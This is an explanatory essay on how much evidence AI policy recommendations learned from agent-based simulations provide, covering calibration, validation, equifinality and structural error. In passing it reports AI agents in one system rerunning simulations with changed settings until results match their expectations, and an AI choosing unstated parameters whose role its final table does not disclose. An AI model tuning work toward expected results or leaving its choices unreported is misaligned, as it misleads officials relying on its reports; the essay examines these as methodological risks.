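# Standards of evidence for AI policy recommendations trained on agent-based simulations

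## How an AI learns a recommendation from simulated people

An agent-based model is a computer model in which many simulated individuals follow rules and interact, and their actions together produce the overall outcome. Transport planners use such models to study traffic, economists to study housing markets and taxes, and epidemiologists to study outbreaks. In recent years researchers have also used AI systems to search these models for policies a government might adopt, such as when to close schools or how to set tax rates. The resulting advice is based on what happened to simulated people, so somebody has to decide whether that is enough evidence to apply the policy to real people.

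### Agents, rules and repeated runs

Axtell and Farmer, in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, list the usual parts of an agent-based model. It has a population of software objects, each with its own data (such as an income or an infection) and its own rules of behaviour. It also has an environment, such as a price level or a network of contacts, and a scheme for deciding who acts when. The rules can be as loose as "seek greater utility" or as specific as cutting prices by 5% when inventory is above target. Modellers usually calculate aggregates, such as the unemployment rate or the number of sick people, from what the individuals do instead of writing equations for them.

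Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024), in *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, describe an agent-based model in symbols. Each of *N* agents has variables *x* that change over time and attributes *a* that stay fixed. The model as a whole has changing variables *y* and constant parameters θ. At each step, the model draws new values of *x* and *y* from a probability distribution that depends on their past values, on *a* and on θ.

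In a small epidemic model, for example, every person in a town is susceptible, infected or recovered. Each person meets 10 others at random each day. An infected person infects each susceptible person they meet with probability 0.03, and recovers at the end of each day with probability 0.2, so the average infection lasts 5 days. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, one case causes on average 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 new cases a day and 10 × 0.03 / 0.2 = 1.5 over the whole infection. Because this is more than 1, the outbreak can grow. In the notation above, *x* is each person's state of health, *y* is today's count of infected people, and θ is the numbers 10, 0.03 and 0.2.

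Chance events in the simulation come from a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. The same seed and starting conditions give exactly the same run. For this reason Epstein (2006), in *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science*, treats every run as a deduction of the outcome from the people, the rules and the seed. A single run is of little use because a different seed can give a very different outcome. If the small model starts with one infected person in a large town, the outbreak dies out by chance in about 63% of runs. In the other 37% it takes off and eventually infects about 58% of the town. The average over all runs is about 22%, an outcome that almost no run produces. Modellers therefore repeat the run many times with different seeds and report the distribution of results.

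Simulating individuals has added little so far, because a compartmental model, which uses equations to track only the total numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people, gives the same 58% with far less computing. Individuals become useful when people differ. Suppose half the town meets 2 people a day and the other half meets 18, so the average is still 10. Sociable people are more likely both to catch the infection and to pass it on. If everyone meets others in proportion to how sociable those others are, an early case now causes about 2.5 further cases instead of 1.5. Equations can handle two groups, but they work much less well once each person has a household, a workplace, a school and some inclination to ignore the rules. *Epicast 2.0* (2025) describes a model of respiratory disease in the United States that has about 324 million agents with 25 attributes each.

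Bonabeau (2002), in *Agent-Based Modeling*, recommends agent-based models when behaviour involves thresholds, memory or learning, when contacts are uneven, and when small fluctuations can grow until averages are misleading. One of Bonabeau's examples is a simulated fire in a room of 200 people with a single exit. After 45 seconds, 44 people have escaped and 5 are injured. With a column about a metre in front of the exit, slightly to one side, 72 have escaped and nobody is injured. Few people would guess that the column helps, but Bonabeau reports that real-world experiments support the result, which is support that most recommendations from simulations lack.

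Regression estimates from past data how one quantity moved with another. It can describe what school closures did where governments tried them, but past data are much less useful when the measure is new or when people change their behaviour in response. An agent-based model can represent the new measure and the response, but somebody has to supply the rules its agents follow. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona concede that these rules can look arbitrary, especially in older models that served as thought experiments. Axtell and Farmer are enthusiastic about the method but see it mostly as a complement to conventional economic models.

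### Verification, calibration and validation

*Verification* is checking that the program matches its description. Suppose the small model's description has infected people recover at the end of the day, but the programmer has them recover at the start, before they meet anyone. The average infected person can then pass the infection on for 4 days instead of 5, and each case causes an average of 1.2 others instead of 1.5. The programmer can find this mistake without data from a real town, by reading the code or comparing its output with the arithmetic above.

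*Calibration* means choosing the model's free parameters so that its output fits observed data. The 10 contacts might come from a survey and the recovery rate from clinical records, but the 0.03 is hard to measure, so the modeller tries different values until the simulated case counts follow the reported ones. Calibration can hide a failure of verification. Fitting the faulty program would give 0.0375 instead, and the curve would match the data just as well.

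*Validation* is testing whether the model represents the real system well enough for a stated purpose. The small model may be good enough for judging whether an outbreak will grow, but not for deciding whether to close schools, however closely it fits the data, because it contains no schools. Epstein mentions a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing fern, but starts with the tip, then adds a few outer branches, then a piece of root. It would mislead anyone who wanted to know how ferns grow.

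Published work does not always distinguish a successful calibration from evidence that a model is effective. In *Optimization of Infectious Disease Intervention Measures Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) calibrated Covasim, a widely used agent-based model of COVID-19, by adjusting the initial number of infections and the transmission rate until the output followed the UK's cumulative cases and deaths from January to May 2020. They took the close match as strong proof that the model was effective, but it shows only that the calibration worked.

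### Learning by trial and reward

Reinforcement learning finds good behaviour by trial and error. Suppose a health officer is in charge of the small model. Every Monday the officer receives the number of infected people, which is the *state*, and either leaves the town alone or halves everyone's contacts for the week, which is the *action*. Halving contacts to 5 a day means each case causes only 0.75 others, so the outbreak shrinks. At the end of the week the officer receives a *reward*, a number that falls with each new infection and falls again if restrictions were in force. After 20 weeks the rewards are added up to give a score, the town resets, and another trial begins.

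A learning program in the officer's place starts by choosing more or less at random. After each batch of trials, it adjusts itself so that choices that led to higher totals become likelier in similar situations. Because it learns from the total, it can find that an early restriction is worthwhile even if it lowers that week's reward. After thousands of trials it has a *decision rule*, a mapping from the observed situation to an action. This rule, which nobody wrote, might amount to "restrict above 40 infected people, relax below 10".

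Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*, trained a program to act as the government of a simulated community of 1,000 people who move hour by hour between homes, schools, shops and other places. The program receives noisy test results and hospital numbers, and it can raise, lower or keep the level of restriction on a five-step scale. Each trial lasts 120 simulated days. The reward falls by 0.4 times the fraction by which critical patients exceed hospital capacity, by up to 0.1 depending on how strict the restrictions are, and by a small extra amount when the level changes. A day with twice as many critical patients as the hospital can take therefore lowers the reward as much as four days of the strictest restrictions. Kompella and colleagues call their scale for the cost of restrictions arbitrary and say that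 real policymakers would have to use real economic costs. No community has put the learned rule into practice.

Trials on this scale can only happen in software. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (2025) describes learning through real-world experiments as infeasible and unethical. The alternatives are historical records and simulators, and most of this work uses simulators. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the program set the strength of lockdown, testing and contact tracing once a week. One version needed almost 2,800 trials of 133 days each before its score settled, or roughly a thousand years of simulated epidemic. In the simulator, their best rule held infections to about 300,000, against 2.9 million under a simulated version of the UK's actual response, and cut the economic loss from 36.61% to 10.25%.

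Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *EpiWorld*, write the same point as mathematics. The aim is to find the decision rule π that maximises the expected value of an objective *J*, when the epidemic evolves according to its true dynamics *P*:

π* = argmax over π of E[*J*], with outcomes drawn from π and *P*

Nobody knows *P*. So the system solves the same problem with a model *f* in its place:

π* = argmax over π of E[*J*], with outcomes drawn from π and *f*

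The rule that solves the second problem works well for the first only to the extent that *f* behaves like *P* in the situations the rule creates.

Machine-learning papers call a decision rule a "policy", and governments use the same word for a tax or a school closure. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), which describes training a simulated tax authority, uses both "tax policy" and "behavioral policy". An *intervention* is an action that someone takes in the real world, such as closing the schools on 3 March. A decision rule determines which intervention to recommend in each situation, so its recommendation can change from one week to the next. Trusting a single closure requires the simulator to be about right in one situation, but trusting the rule requires it to be about right wherever the rule might lead, including situations that no real town has ever been in.

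### Where AI comes in

Optimising a decision rule is the oldest of three uses of AI in this work. The optimiser need not use reinforcement learning. In *EpiWorld*, a large language model proposes interventions and a neural network trained on epidemic records predicts the effects of each. Memon and colleagues report up to 59% fewer hospitalisations on historical COVID-19 and influenza data. That figure must be a model's estimate, since each region experienced only one response. They present the system as support for health authorities, whose experts would still approve each recommendation. *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (2026) also uses a language model as the policymaker, with a conventional epidemic model simulating the effects of its decisions.

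AI can also play the simulated people. These agents have traditionally followed fixed rules or thresholds, but *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes agents that reason in language and carry memories from one decision to the next.

The newest job for an AI is to build and run the model and then write up the advice. In *PolicySimEval*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o twenty policy-modelling tasks to complete from start to finish, and its best score for overlap with an expert's text was 24.5%. By July 2026 this kind of work was routine. In *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents*, Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to compare vaccination strategies for a new virus in Italy. The epidemic model was compartmental, but the procedure would be much the same for an agent-based model. Claude configured the model, ran four scenarios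 and interpreted the results. In one session, hospital occupancy peaked at 94,781 beds without vaccination, at 15,299 with moderate vaccination plus temporary cuts in school and workplace contacts, and at 3,183 with rapid vaccination alone. Claude advised investing in rollout speed first.

The instructions said only that the rollout should be "slow", "moderate" or "rapid". Claude chose the numbers. In this session "rapid" meant 1% of susceptible people a day, which in a country of 59.4 million is nearly 600,000 people a day at the start. The model did not account for whether Italy could do that. "Moderate" meant half that rate. If Claude had set the two rates equal, the strategy with the extra contact cuts would almost certainly not have come second. In four sessions with the same prompt, Claude chose different rates each time, though always in the same order. The final table gives the rates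 alongside the bed counts, but it does not show that Claude picked them or that other sessions used different ones.

In *Eco3S* (2026), AI agents write a social simulation, run it and examine the results. If the results differ from the agents' expectations (for instance, if rebellion rates are too low), the agents diagnose a likely cause, change the settings or the prompts, and run the simulation again. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but it also means the final result will tend to match the expectation, whether or not it was correct.

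In each of these arrangements, an official receives advice that has worked only on simulated people. Checking the simulator's predictions against real outcomes is not enough to justify acting on that advice. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) point out in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that nobody observes what would have happened under the alternatives. A city that closes its schools in March, for example, cannot observe the same March with the schools open. A simulator could match every death in the actual epidemic and still be wrong about the difference the closure made.

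## What it means for a simulation to be credible

A simulation can be credible only for a particular purpose, and it is credible for that purpose when there is good reason to be confident in the inference the purpose requires. Calling a simulation credible therefore means little until someone names the conclusion they want to draw from it.

Many definitions of credibility don't require a good reason to believe the model. *[In]Credible Models* (2024), which examines how governments could assess agent-based models, collects several that call a model credible if decision-makers accept its results as correct or are willing to act on them. By these definitions, a bad model would be credible if decision-makers believed it. The paper mentions a fishery model that was considered credible even though it overestimated how fast cod reproduce. The overfishing that followed nearly destroyed the North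 Atlantic cod population. The paper itself defines credibility as "a measure of confidence in the model's inferential capability". It warns against too much confidence and also against too little, because a government that rejects a good model loses useful advice.

Climate scientists already judge models by how well they suit a particular purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* describes how they gave some models in a recent generation less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

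### What modellers build simulations for

A simulation built for *prediction* must forecast something its builders do not yet know, such as next winter's hospital admissions, reliably and accurately enough to be useful. One built for *explanation* must show how a plausible chain of causes could produce what people have already observed. For example, a simulation of rice farming in Bali showed how agreements made through a network of temples could regulate farmers' water use, but it could not predict where else such a system would develop.

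An *illustration* only has to make an idea clear or show that something is possible. The best-known example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which simulated households move if too few of their neighbours are like them. *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (Thompson and Derr, 2009) points out that the model's neighbourhoods can become segregated even when everyone would prefer an integrated one. This shows that segregation need not come from strong prejudice, but it is not evidence of what caused segregation in any actual city. Modellers also use simulations for *exploring possibilities*, running a set of mechanisms under many conditions to learn how they behave, without yet making claims about a real place.

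In *shared learning*, people build a model together to find out where they agree. Cattle herders and forestry officials in northern Thailand, who were in conflict over land, helped researchers build a simulation of grazing and vegetation. The herders asked for changes to the simulation to try out new ways of managing pasture. Some of the other participants had at first refused to meet the herders, but the two sides eventually designed a joint field experiment.

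A simulation that works for one purpose may not work for another. In the Cévennes, in southern France, farmers played role-playing games supported by a simulation of pine trees spreading into their pastures. They then asked to use the simulation to plan how to manage the pines, but it was too coarse for that, and the researchers had to design a version with finer spatial detail.

*Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of adequacy for purpose. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose, which can happen by luck. It is adequate for a type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. Officials need the second kind. A type of use includes the user, the method and the circumstances, so changing any of them can make an adequate model inadequate. An epidemiologist who compares four plans in a simulator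 is using it differently from an optimiser that tries a million, even if the code and the town are the same. Evidence that the simulator works for the epidemiologist therefore does not settle whether it works for the optimiser.

### Forecasts, effects and rankings

Officials who ask a modeller about school closures may want to know how many people will fall ill if nothing changes, how many infections a closure would prevent, or whether closing schools is better than closing offices. People can easily mistake a good answer to one of these questions for evidence that the model answers the others well.

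Suppose that in a certain town 6,000 people will be infected if nothing changes. Closing the schools would prevent 1,000 of those infections and closing the offices would prevent 1,050. Nobody in a real town could know all of these numbers, but they make it possible to compare three imaginary models:

| | Infections if nothing changes | Prevented by closing schools | Prevented by closing offices |
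|---|---|---|---|
| The town | 6,000 | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Model A | 9,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Model B | 8,000 | 1,040 | 1,010 |
| Model C | 6,000 | 2,500 | 500 |

Model A gets the ranking right but makes both effects at least three times too large. Model B estimates both effects to within 4% but gets the ranking wrong. Model C's forecast is perfect, but all its other results are wrong.

If the town has to close one or the other, and both cost the same, Model A leads to the right choice. Following either of the other models would lead to 50 more infections. But if the town thinks a closure is worthwhile only when it prevents at least 2,000 infections, it should close neither, and only Model B leads to that choice. Doing nothing is nearly always an option, so even ranking the options usually depends on estimating the size of each effect roughly correctly. A reward that weighs infections against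 restrictions, like the one Kompella and colleagues used, depends on this too. If the simulator overestimates what restrictions achieve, the program will learn to restrict too much.

In practice, simulations' rankings of interventions seem more robust than their estimates of effect size. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* compares projections from several research groups. Their models generally agreed on which interventions were better, which surprised the researchers, and every model ranked full reopening worst. The projected numbers of infections, however, varied widely. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* describes similar agreement among models of Ebola, and notes that decision-makers rarely need to know which model is correct, only which action is best.

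Agreement between models is encouraging, but they can all be wrong about the world, especially if they all leave out the same thing. Ranking full reopening worst is also a weak test, since almost any model in which contact spreads disease would do so. Officials most need help with close comparisons, where a small error can reverse the ranking.

### The argument that validation is impossible

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. Their examples were models of groundwater and geochemistry, which engineers were using to assess a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada. They had no doubt that the same was true of many biological and economic models. By "verification" they meant proving a model true, which is much more than checking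 its code. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is possible to prove a statement true only in a closed system, where nothing outside the statement can affect the outcome. Someone who says "if it rains tomorrow, I will stay home" may sincerely mean it and still go out in the rain because of a death in the family.
2. Models of natural systems are never closed. Nobody has complete data for their inputs, they average over fine detail, and the measurements themselves rest on assumptions.
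3. A prediction therefore depends on many supporting assumptions as well as on the model's main idea. If it fails, the modeller may be unable to tell which of them was wrong, and will typically adjust the model until it fits.
4. If the prediction succeeds, the model may still be wrong, because different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel out. To infer that a model is true because its predictions came true is a fallacy, like inferring that it must be raining because the person is at home.
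5. A model that fits the past can also fail in the future, because small errors grow or conditions change. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that went back to check models against later events. None of the models had predicted the future accurately.

They conclude that observations can only ever confirm a model partially, and that its main value is as a guide to further study.

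The fourth step matters most for policy. In the small epidemic model, 10 contacts a day with a 0.03 chance of infection per contact produce almost the same outbreak as 5 contacts with a 0.06 chance, so case counts would hardly distinguish the two. But a rule that limits everyone to 5 contacts a day would halve transmission if people have 10, and do nothing if they already have 5.

The first two steps establish less than they seem to. Oreskes and colleagues accept that nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis, so a model that falls short of proof is in the same position as the rest of science. This lack of proof is a good reason to avoid the word "verified" in a report to a minister, but a weak reason to ignore the model.

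### Testing whether a model is fit for its purpose

Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, argued that validating a model means showing that it meets stated performance requirements for its intended use in a stated context, not proving it true. A model for planning hospital staffing, for instance, might have to predict admissions a week ahead to within 15% in at least nine of the next ten weeks, a test it could fail. If it passes and a new virus variant then arrives, the context has changed and the modeller has to test it again. For Rykiel, the theory behind the model remains provisional however many such tests the model passes.

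Parker adds that asking whether a model is true is usually pointless, because its builders knew from the start that some of its assumptions were false. They can instead test the hypothesis that it is adequate for a given purpose. Sometimes they can reject that hypothesis without any data. For example, a climate model that does not represent the ocean's internal movements cannot show how those movements will change.

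Oreskes and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply and objected that somebody still has to decide what counts as adequate. If no model can meet a requirement, modellers can relax it until one does. This is a fair worry, and Rykiel's complaint that ecological modellers commonly fail to state their criteria gives it some support. The remedy is to settle the criteria before the test, and preferably to have someone other than the modellers set them, as formal accreditation schemes do.

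A more serious difficulty is that nobody can directly test a model for many of the purposes that matter most in policy. Parker discusses a model built to rank water policies for the Rhine delta through to 2100, under several scenarios of climate change. At most one of those scenarios will happen, so the researchers checked the model indirectly. For example, they tested whether it correctly placed past lake levels above or below the point where serious damage begins, and whether changes to the simulated dikes reduced flood damage by amounts that experts and local stakeholders found plausible. The model passed, but as Parker notes, the researchers did not explain why passing these checks was enough. If the experts had been wrong about dikes, a model with the same error would have passed too. Rykiel's reply therefore works well for a forecast that events will soon confirm or refute, but less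 well for the effect of a measure that nobody has tried.

### What should earn a model a place in policy

Some people make a strong case that a model should be used in policy only if it has predicted successfully. Modellers can adjust a model until it reproduces the past, but they cannot adjust it to fit data that do not exist yet. Thompson and Derr argue that explanation cannot replace prediction, because an explanation is strong only insofar as it predicts. Plate tectonics, for example, explains and predicts roughly where earthquakes happen, but it neither explains nor predicts the date of a particular earthquake. And when a government closes schools and workplaces because of a model's results, the people affected can reasonably ask for more evidence than a plausible explanation.

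Troitzsch (2009), in *Not All Explanations Predict Satisfactorily, and Not All Good Predictions Explain*, separates three kinds of prediction: what kinds of behaviour a system is capable of, what kind it will show in the near future, and what state it will reach. A good explanation always supplies the first, but not always the last. A good prediction can also rest on a bad explanation. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses very well with a wrong model, which would have been useless for working out what would happen if the moon's orbit changed. Because policy is mostly about changing things, the relevant success is in predicting the effects of interventions, and no model has a record of doing that for a new intervention. A rule that strictly required such a record would leave officials to decide about new measures without any model.

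In *Why Model?*, Epstein (2008) argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic will unfold is already running a model, but its assumptions are hidden and nobody has checked whether they are consistent. When such people ask "Can you validate your model?", Epstein replies, "Can you validate yours?" If a model is written down, other people can replicate it, change its assumptions and find the point at which the advice changes. Epstein lists sixteen reasons other than prediction for building a model, including putting plausible bounds on outcomes, revealing trade-offs and disciplining the policy debate. Policymakers still have to use judgement, but a written model leaves them better informed.

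This argument is a good defence of using models in a discussion among people who understand and can question them, but a much weaker defence of following a rule that a learning program found. A rule consisting of thousands of numerical weights does little to discipline anyone's thinking, and officials may trust it more than their own guess. Oreskes and colleagues, who also value models mainly as aids to thought, warn that a model can confirm its users' biases.

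On a third view, a model is credible partly because the people it affects helped to build it. Modellers have no special authority to decide which harms to count or how much error is tolerable. The people who would live under a set of restrictions could well supply a better scale of costs than the arbitrary one Kompella and colleagues used. They may also know things the modellers do not, such as which rules their neighbours would ignore.

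Participation can also bring a model's builders and users closer together. Wallis (2026) uses a case from microbiome research in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor standard when the people who generate data are separate from those who use them. Machine-learning researchers face a similar gap when they train a decision rule on a simulator that others built for a different purpose.

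But participation also has risks. The most powerful participants can steer the model towards their interests, and people who help build it can come to trust its predictions more than the evidence supports. A town's residents might agree on every value in the reward function and recognise themselves in the simulated households, and the model could still be wrong about the effects of closing the schools.

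## Calibration: fitting the simulation to data

When a model is a simple equation, a statistician can calibrate it by writing a formula for the probability of the observed data given each parameter value (the *likelihood*) and picking the value that makes the data most probable. Almost no agent-based model has such a formula, so the modeller has to run the simulation with many parameter values and compare the output with the data.

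### Simulated moments

The *method of simulated moments* reduces both the data and the output to a few summary numbers, called moments, and looks for the parameters that bring the two sets closest together. It chooses θ to minimise

(m_obs − m_sim(θ))ᵀ W (m_obs − m_sim(θ))

Here θ is the list of parameters to fit, m_obs is the list of moments in the real data, and m_sim(θ) is the same list averaged over many runs with parameters θ. The difference between the two lists of moments is a list of gaps. W is a square table of weights, and the ᵀ turns the column of gaps into a row so that the multiplication produces a single score. If W is zero everywhere off its diagonal, the score is a weighted sum of the squared gaps. The off-diagonal entries account for correlated moments.

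Suppose an epidemic in a town of 10,000 infected 5,800 people and peaked on day 70. With one trial value of θ, the runs average 5,400 infections and a peak on day 80. The squared gaps are 160,000 and 100, so without weights the timing would hardly affect the score. If infections typically vary by about 200 from run to run and the peak by about 10 days, the modeller can divide the squared gaps by 200² and 10². The score is then 4 + 1 = 5, and an optimiser tries other values of θ until it can't lower the score any further. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona consider weighting each moment by the inverse of its uncertainty the most principled choice, although many modellers weight all moments equally.

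The method returns a single best θ. To find out how uncertain it is, the modeller has to repeat the calibration on resampled data. This takes a lot of computation, since one calibration may already require thousands of runs, according to Choi and Choi (2026), in *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets*. Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance*, add that the choice of moments is arbitrary and that different choices can lead to different estimates.

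A bad choice of calibration score can be hard to notice. Platt (2019), in *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods*, generated a series whose volatility rose from 0.1 to 0.2 partway through, and then tried to recover those two numbers. Two different optimisers, using simulated moments, estimated both as 1. They had minimised the score correctly, but Platt had calculated the moments over the whole series, which hid the change in volatility.

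### Approximate Bayesian computation

*Approximate Bayesian computation* returns a distribution of parameter values. The modeller starts with a *prior*, which describes how plausible each value is before looking at the data. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Draw a value of θ at random from the prior.
2. Run the simulation with that value and calculate the summary numbers.
3. Repeat the first two steps thousands of times.
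4. Keep the draws whose summary numbers are closest to the real ones, for example the closest 10%, and discard the rest.

The remaining draws approximate the *posterior*, the distribution of values still plausible given the data. In the small epidemic model, a modeller who is sure of the 10 contacts might draw 5,000 infection probabilities between 0.01 and 0.07, and the 500 that fit the data best might lie between 0.027 and 0.033. But the width of that range comes from the 10% rule, because a tenth of the draws will cover about a tenth of the original range however good the data are. Keeping only the closest 1% would narrow the range, but the modeller would need ten times as many runs to keep 500 draws.

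Discarding most of the runs is wasteful, and the waste grows with the number of parameters, because a random draw is then unlikely to be close in every respect. However, the method needs few runs to test. Carrella (2021), in *No Free Lunch when Estimating Simulation Parameters*, gives the example of testing five algorithms on 500 artificial data sets, with 1,000 runs per calibration. The test would take 2.5 million runs if the algorithms searched afresh each time, but only 1,000 if they all worked from one shared table of random draws.

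### Neural and differentiable methods

Even a run that lands far from the data contains information about how the output depends on θ. Carrella, Bailey and Madsen (2020), in *Calibrating Agent-Based Models with Linear Regressions*, use this information by fitting a regression across all the simulated runs that predicts the parameters from the summary numbers. They then put the real summary numbers into the regression to estimate the parameters. *Neural posterior estimation* replaces the regression with a neural network that outputs a whole distribution for θ. Once the simulations have been run and the network trained, it can process new data almost instantly, which is convenient when case counts arrive every week. But the network has learned only from simulated epidemics, so if the real one resembles none of them, the network can return a narrow distribution around a wrong value.

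A *surrogate* is a fast statistical model, often a neural network, that learns to predict the simulation's summary numbers from θ. An optimiser can search the surrogate and run the full simulation only for promising values, which Choi and Choi say reduces the number of full runs by orders of magnitude. The method that uses the surrogate determines whether the modeller gets a point or a distribution, and any errors in the surrogate carry over into the result.

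*Differentiable* simulators let the software calculate how a tiny change in each parameter would change the output. The optimiser can use this to choose which way to adjust the parameters, which helps greatly when there are dozens of them. Platt's 2019 comparison treated such methods as unavailable for simulations of this kind. Since then, some modellers have made them work with automatic differentiation, which is also used to train neural networks. The main difficulty is that agents' states are often all-or-nothing. A simulated person is either infected or not, so raising a parameter from 0.03 to 0.0301 will usually change nothing in a small run. Modellers get around this by replacing abrupt changes with smooth approximations, but they are then calibrating a slightly different model. The result is a single set of parameter values, or a distribution over them if the gradients guide a Bayesian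 method.

### Testing the methods on known answers

Nobody knows the true parameters behind real data, so Platt tested four calibration methods on models with known parameters, treating the models' output as real data and checking how closely each method recovered the parameters. The methods were simulated moments, two newer measures of distance, and a Bayesian method that estimates the likelihood from simulated output. The Bayesian method came closest in most of the tests. On a time-series model with five parameters to estimate, its estimate was 0.17 from the true values, while the others were between 0.65 and 1.04 away.

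Platt then applied it to an agent-based model of the UK housing market with roughly 100 parameters. The estimates were reasonably close when four parameters were unknown. When 19 were unknown, 11 estimates were off by no more than 15% of the range searched, but five were off by more than 35%. Platt used only one of the model's output series, so more data might have helped. Still, most serious policy models have far more than four uncertain parameters.

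Carrella compared nine algorithms on 41 models, 21 of them agent-based, and found that none was best overall. Each algorithm was the best for at least one parameter and failed on at least one that another could recover. Switching from the median algorithm to the best one improved accuracy about six times as much as quadrupling the number of runs. Carrella tested only algorithms that work from a shared table of runs, which excludes both simulated moments and Platt's Bayesian method, so the lack of an overall winner conflicts less with Platt's result than it seems to.

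Ten of the 21 agent-based models had at least one parameter that none of the nine algorithms could recover. In one model of COVID-19 in the United States, the share of people wearing N95 masks ranged only from 0 to 5%, too little to affect the overall epidemic noticeably. In a model of Ebola, the parameter for contact tracing was impossible to recover because the effectiveness of a serum and the delay in giving it mattered much more. An official who wanted advice on contact tracing would learn very little from that model, even if it fit the data well.

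A method that returns a distribution can also understate uncertainty. Carrella checked how often the algorithms' 95% intervals contained the true value. With a neural-network version of approximate Bayesian computation, the intervals for 42 parameters contained it less than 60% of the time.

### Equifinality

*Equifinality* is the case in which different parameter values or mechanisms fit the same data equally well. Suppose two teams calibrate the small epidemic model to the same case counts. An infection still lasts five days on average, but the teams arrive at different numbers of contacts:

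| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts per day | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of infection per contact | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New cases per case | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| New cases per case if nobody may have more than 8 contacts a day | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The two models produce almost identical outbreaks. But if the town caps contacts at eight a day, Team 1's model predicts that the epidemic can still grow, and that an outbreak that takes off will eventually infect about 31% of the town instead of 58%. Team 2's model predicts that the epidemic will shrink, with each imported case leading to about four more.

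Any pair of values that multiplies to 0.3 will fit. Simulated moments would return one of these pairs, more or less arbitrarily. Approximate Bayesian computation would return the whole range, which better reflects the uncertainty, but how probable each pair looks would depend on the prior. The cap stops the epidemic if people normally have more than 12 contacts a day. If the modeller initially considers every average from 5 to 20 equally plausible, and does the same for infection probabilities over a wide range, the posterior will give the cap about a 37% chance of working. If the modeller starts with 10 to 20 contacts instead, the chance rises to about 74%, even though the case counts are the same. Fagiolo and colleagues warn that the prior can create an artificial peak where the data cannot distinguish between values.

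Other kinds of data would distinguish the two models. The easiest to collect is probably a survey that asks people how many others they met yesterday. Even if the answers had a standard deviation of 10, the average from 400 randomly chosen people would usually be within 1 of the true average, which is close enough to tell 10 from 15. Health workers could also follow up people who had met an infected person. Of 1,000 such contacts, about 30 would catch the disease if Team 1 were right and about 20 if Team 2 were right. Chance alone could easily move each number by 5, so telling the models apart this way would take several thousand contacts. A holiday week in which most people met about eight others would also distinguish them, since cases would keep rising in one model and fall in the other. Pattern-oriented modelling is a general method for checking a model against several kinds of evidence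 at once.

### How much of a model comes from data

Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona classify economic agent-based models by how data-driven they are, using two criteria. The first is that the modellers took at least one characteristic of every agent from data, such as each household's income or each firm's size. The second is that the model follows at least one real series over time, such as quarterly output, instead of only matching summary numbers like its average and volatility. They call a model data-driven if it meets either criterion, and most data-driven if it meets both.

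Before 2015, economists building macroeconomic agent-based models usually drew the agents' starting values from theoretical distributions and tried to match general statistical features of the economy. A 2023 model by Poledna and colleagues instead starts with agents based on several real data sets and forecasts actual economic series.

A simulator built for training AI may have much weaker links to data. In *ABIDES-Economist*, Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2024) describe an artificial economy in which households, firms, a central bank and a government can all learn by trial and reward. They took the differences between agents from the economic literature, partly because no public data set describes each agent, and they demonstrated the simulator on two hypothetical scenarios. The simulator would probably not count as data-driven by the two questions above. It can still be useful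 for developing learning methods, but a tax rule learned there would need much more support before a government used it.

The classification measures how much data went into a model, not how accurate the model is. A simulated town could copy every household from a census and still have the wrong infection probability or leave out an important behaviour.

### Structural error

Platt and Carrella both used data that came from the model itself, so the model was correct by construction. A model of a real town never is. *Structural error* is the error that remains at the best parameter values because the model's mechanisms are wrong or missing. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed including it explicitly:

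observation = model output at θ + structural error + measurement noise

Ordinary calibration leaves out the middle term. It therefore treats every mismatch as noise or a wrong value of θ, and shifts θ to compensate for whatever the model lacks.

O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, demonstrates this with an example from his earlier work with Brynjarsdóttir. A machine turns effort into work at a rate of 0.65 but loses some work to friction, with greater losses at high effort. The model has no friction, so work is a constant multiplied by effort. Fitting that constant to 11 measurements gives 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 measurements it gives 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012. With unlimited data it gives exactly 0.565, with no uncertainty.

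The true value is about three standard deviations from the first estimate and more than six from the second. More data makes the result worse in this sense because the standard deviation reflects only the noise, which averages out, while the error from friction remains. The error also depends on which levels of effort are measured. If the measurements cover only higher levels, the estimate settles at 0.529.

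The same thing can happen in an epidemic. Suppose that in a real town, as in the earlier example, half the people meet 2 others a day and half meet 18, so each early case causes about 2.5 others. A modeller who assumes that everyone meets 10 people a day can match this early growth perfectly, but only by raising the infection probability from its true value of 0.03 to 0.049. The fitted model then predicts that the epidemic will infect about 89% of the town, when the true figure is about 56%. It also greatly underestimates the effect of the cap of eight contacts. In the real town, the cap affects only the sociable half, who do most of the spreading, and reduces new cases per case to about 1.0. In the fitted model, it reduces them only to 2.0. An official who relied on that model would probably reject a measure that would have nearly stopped the epidemic from growing.

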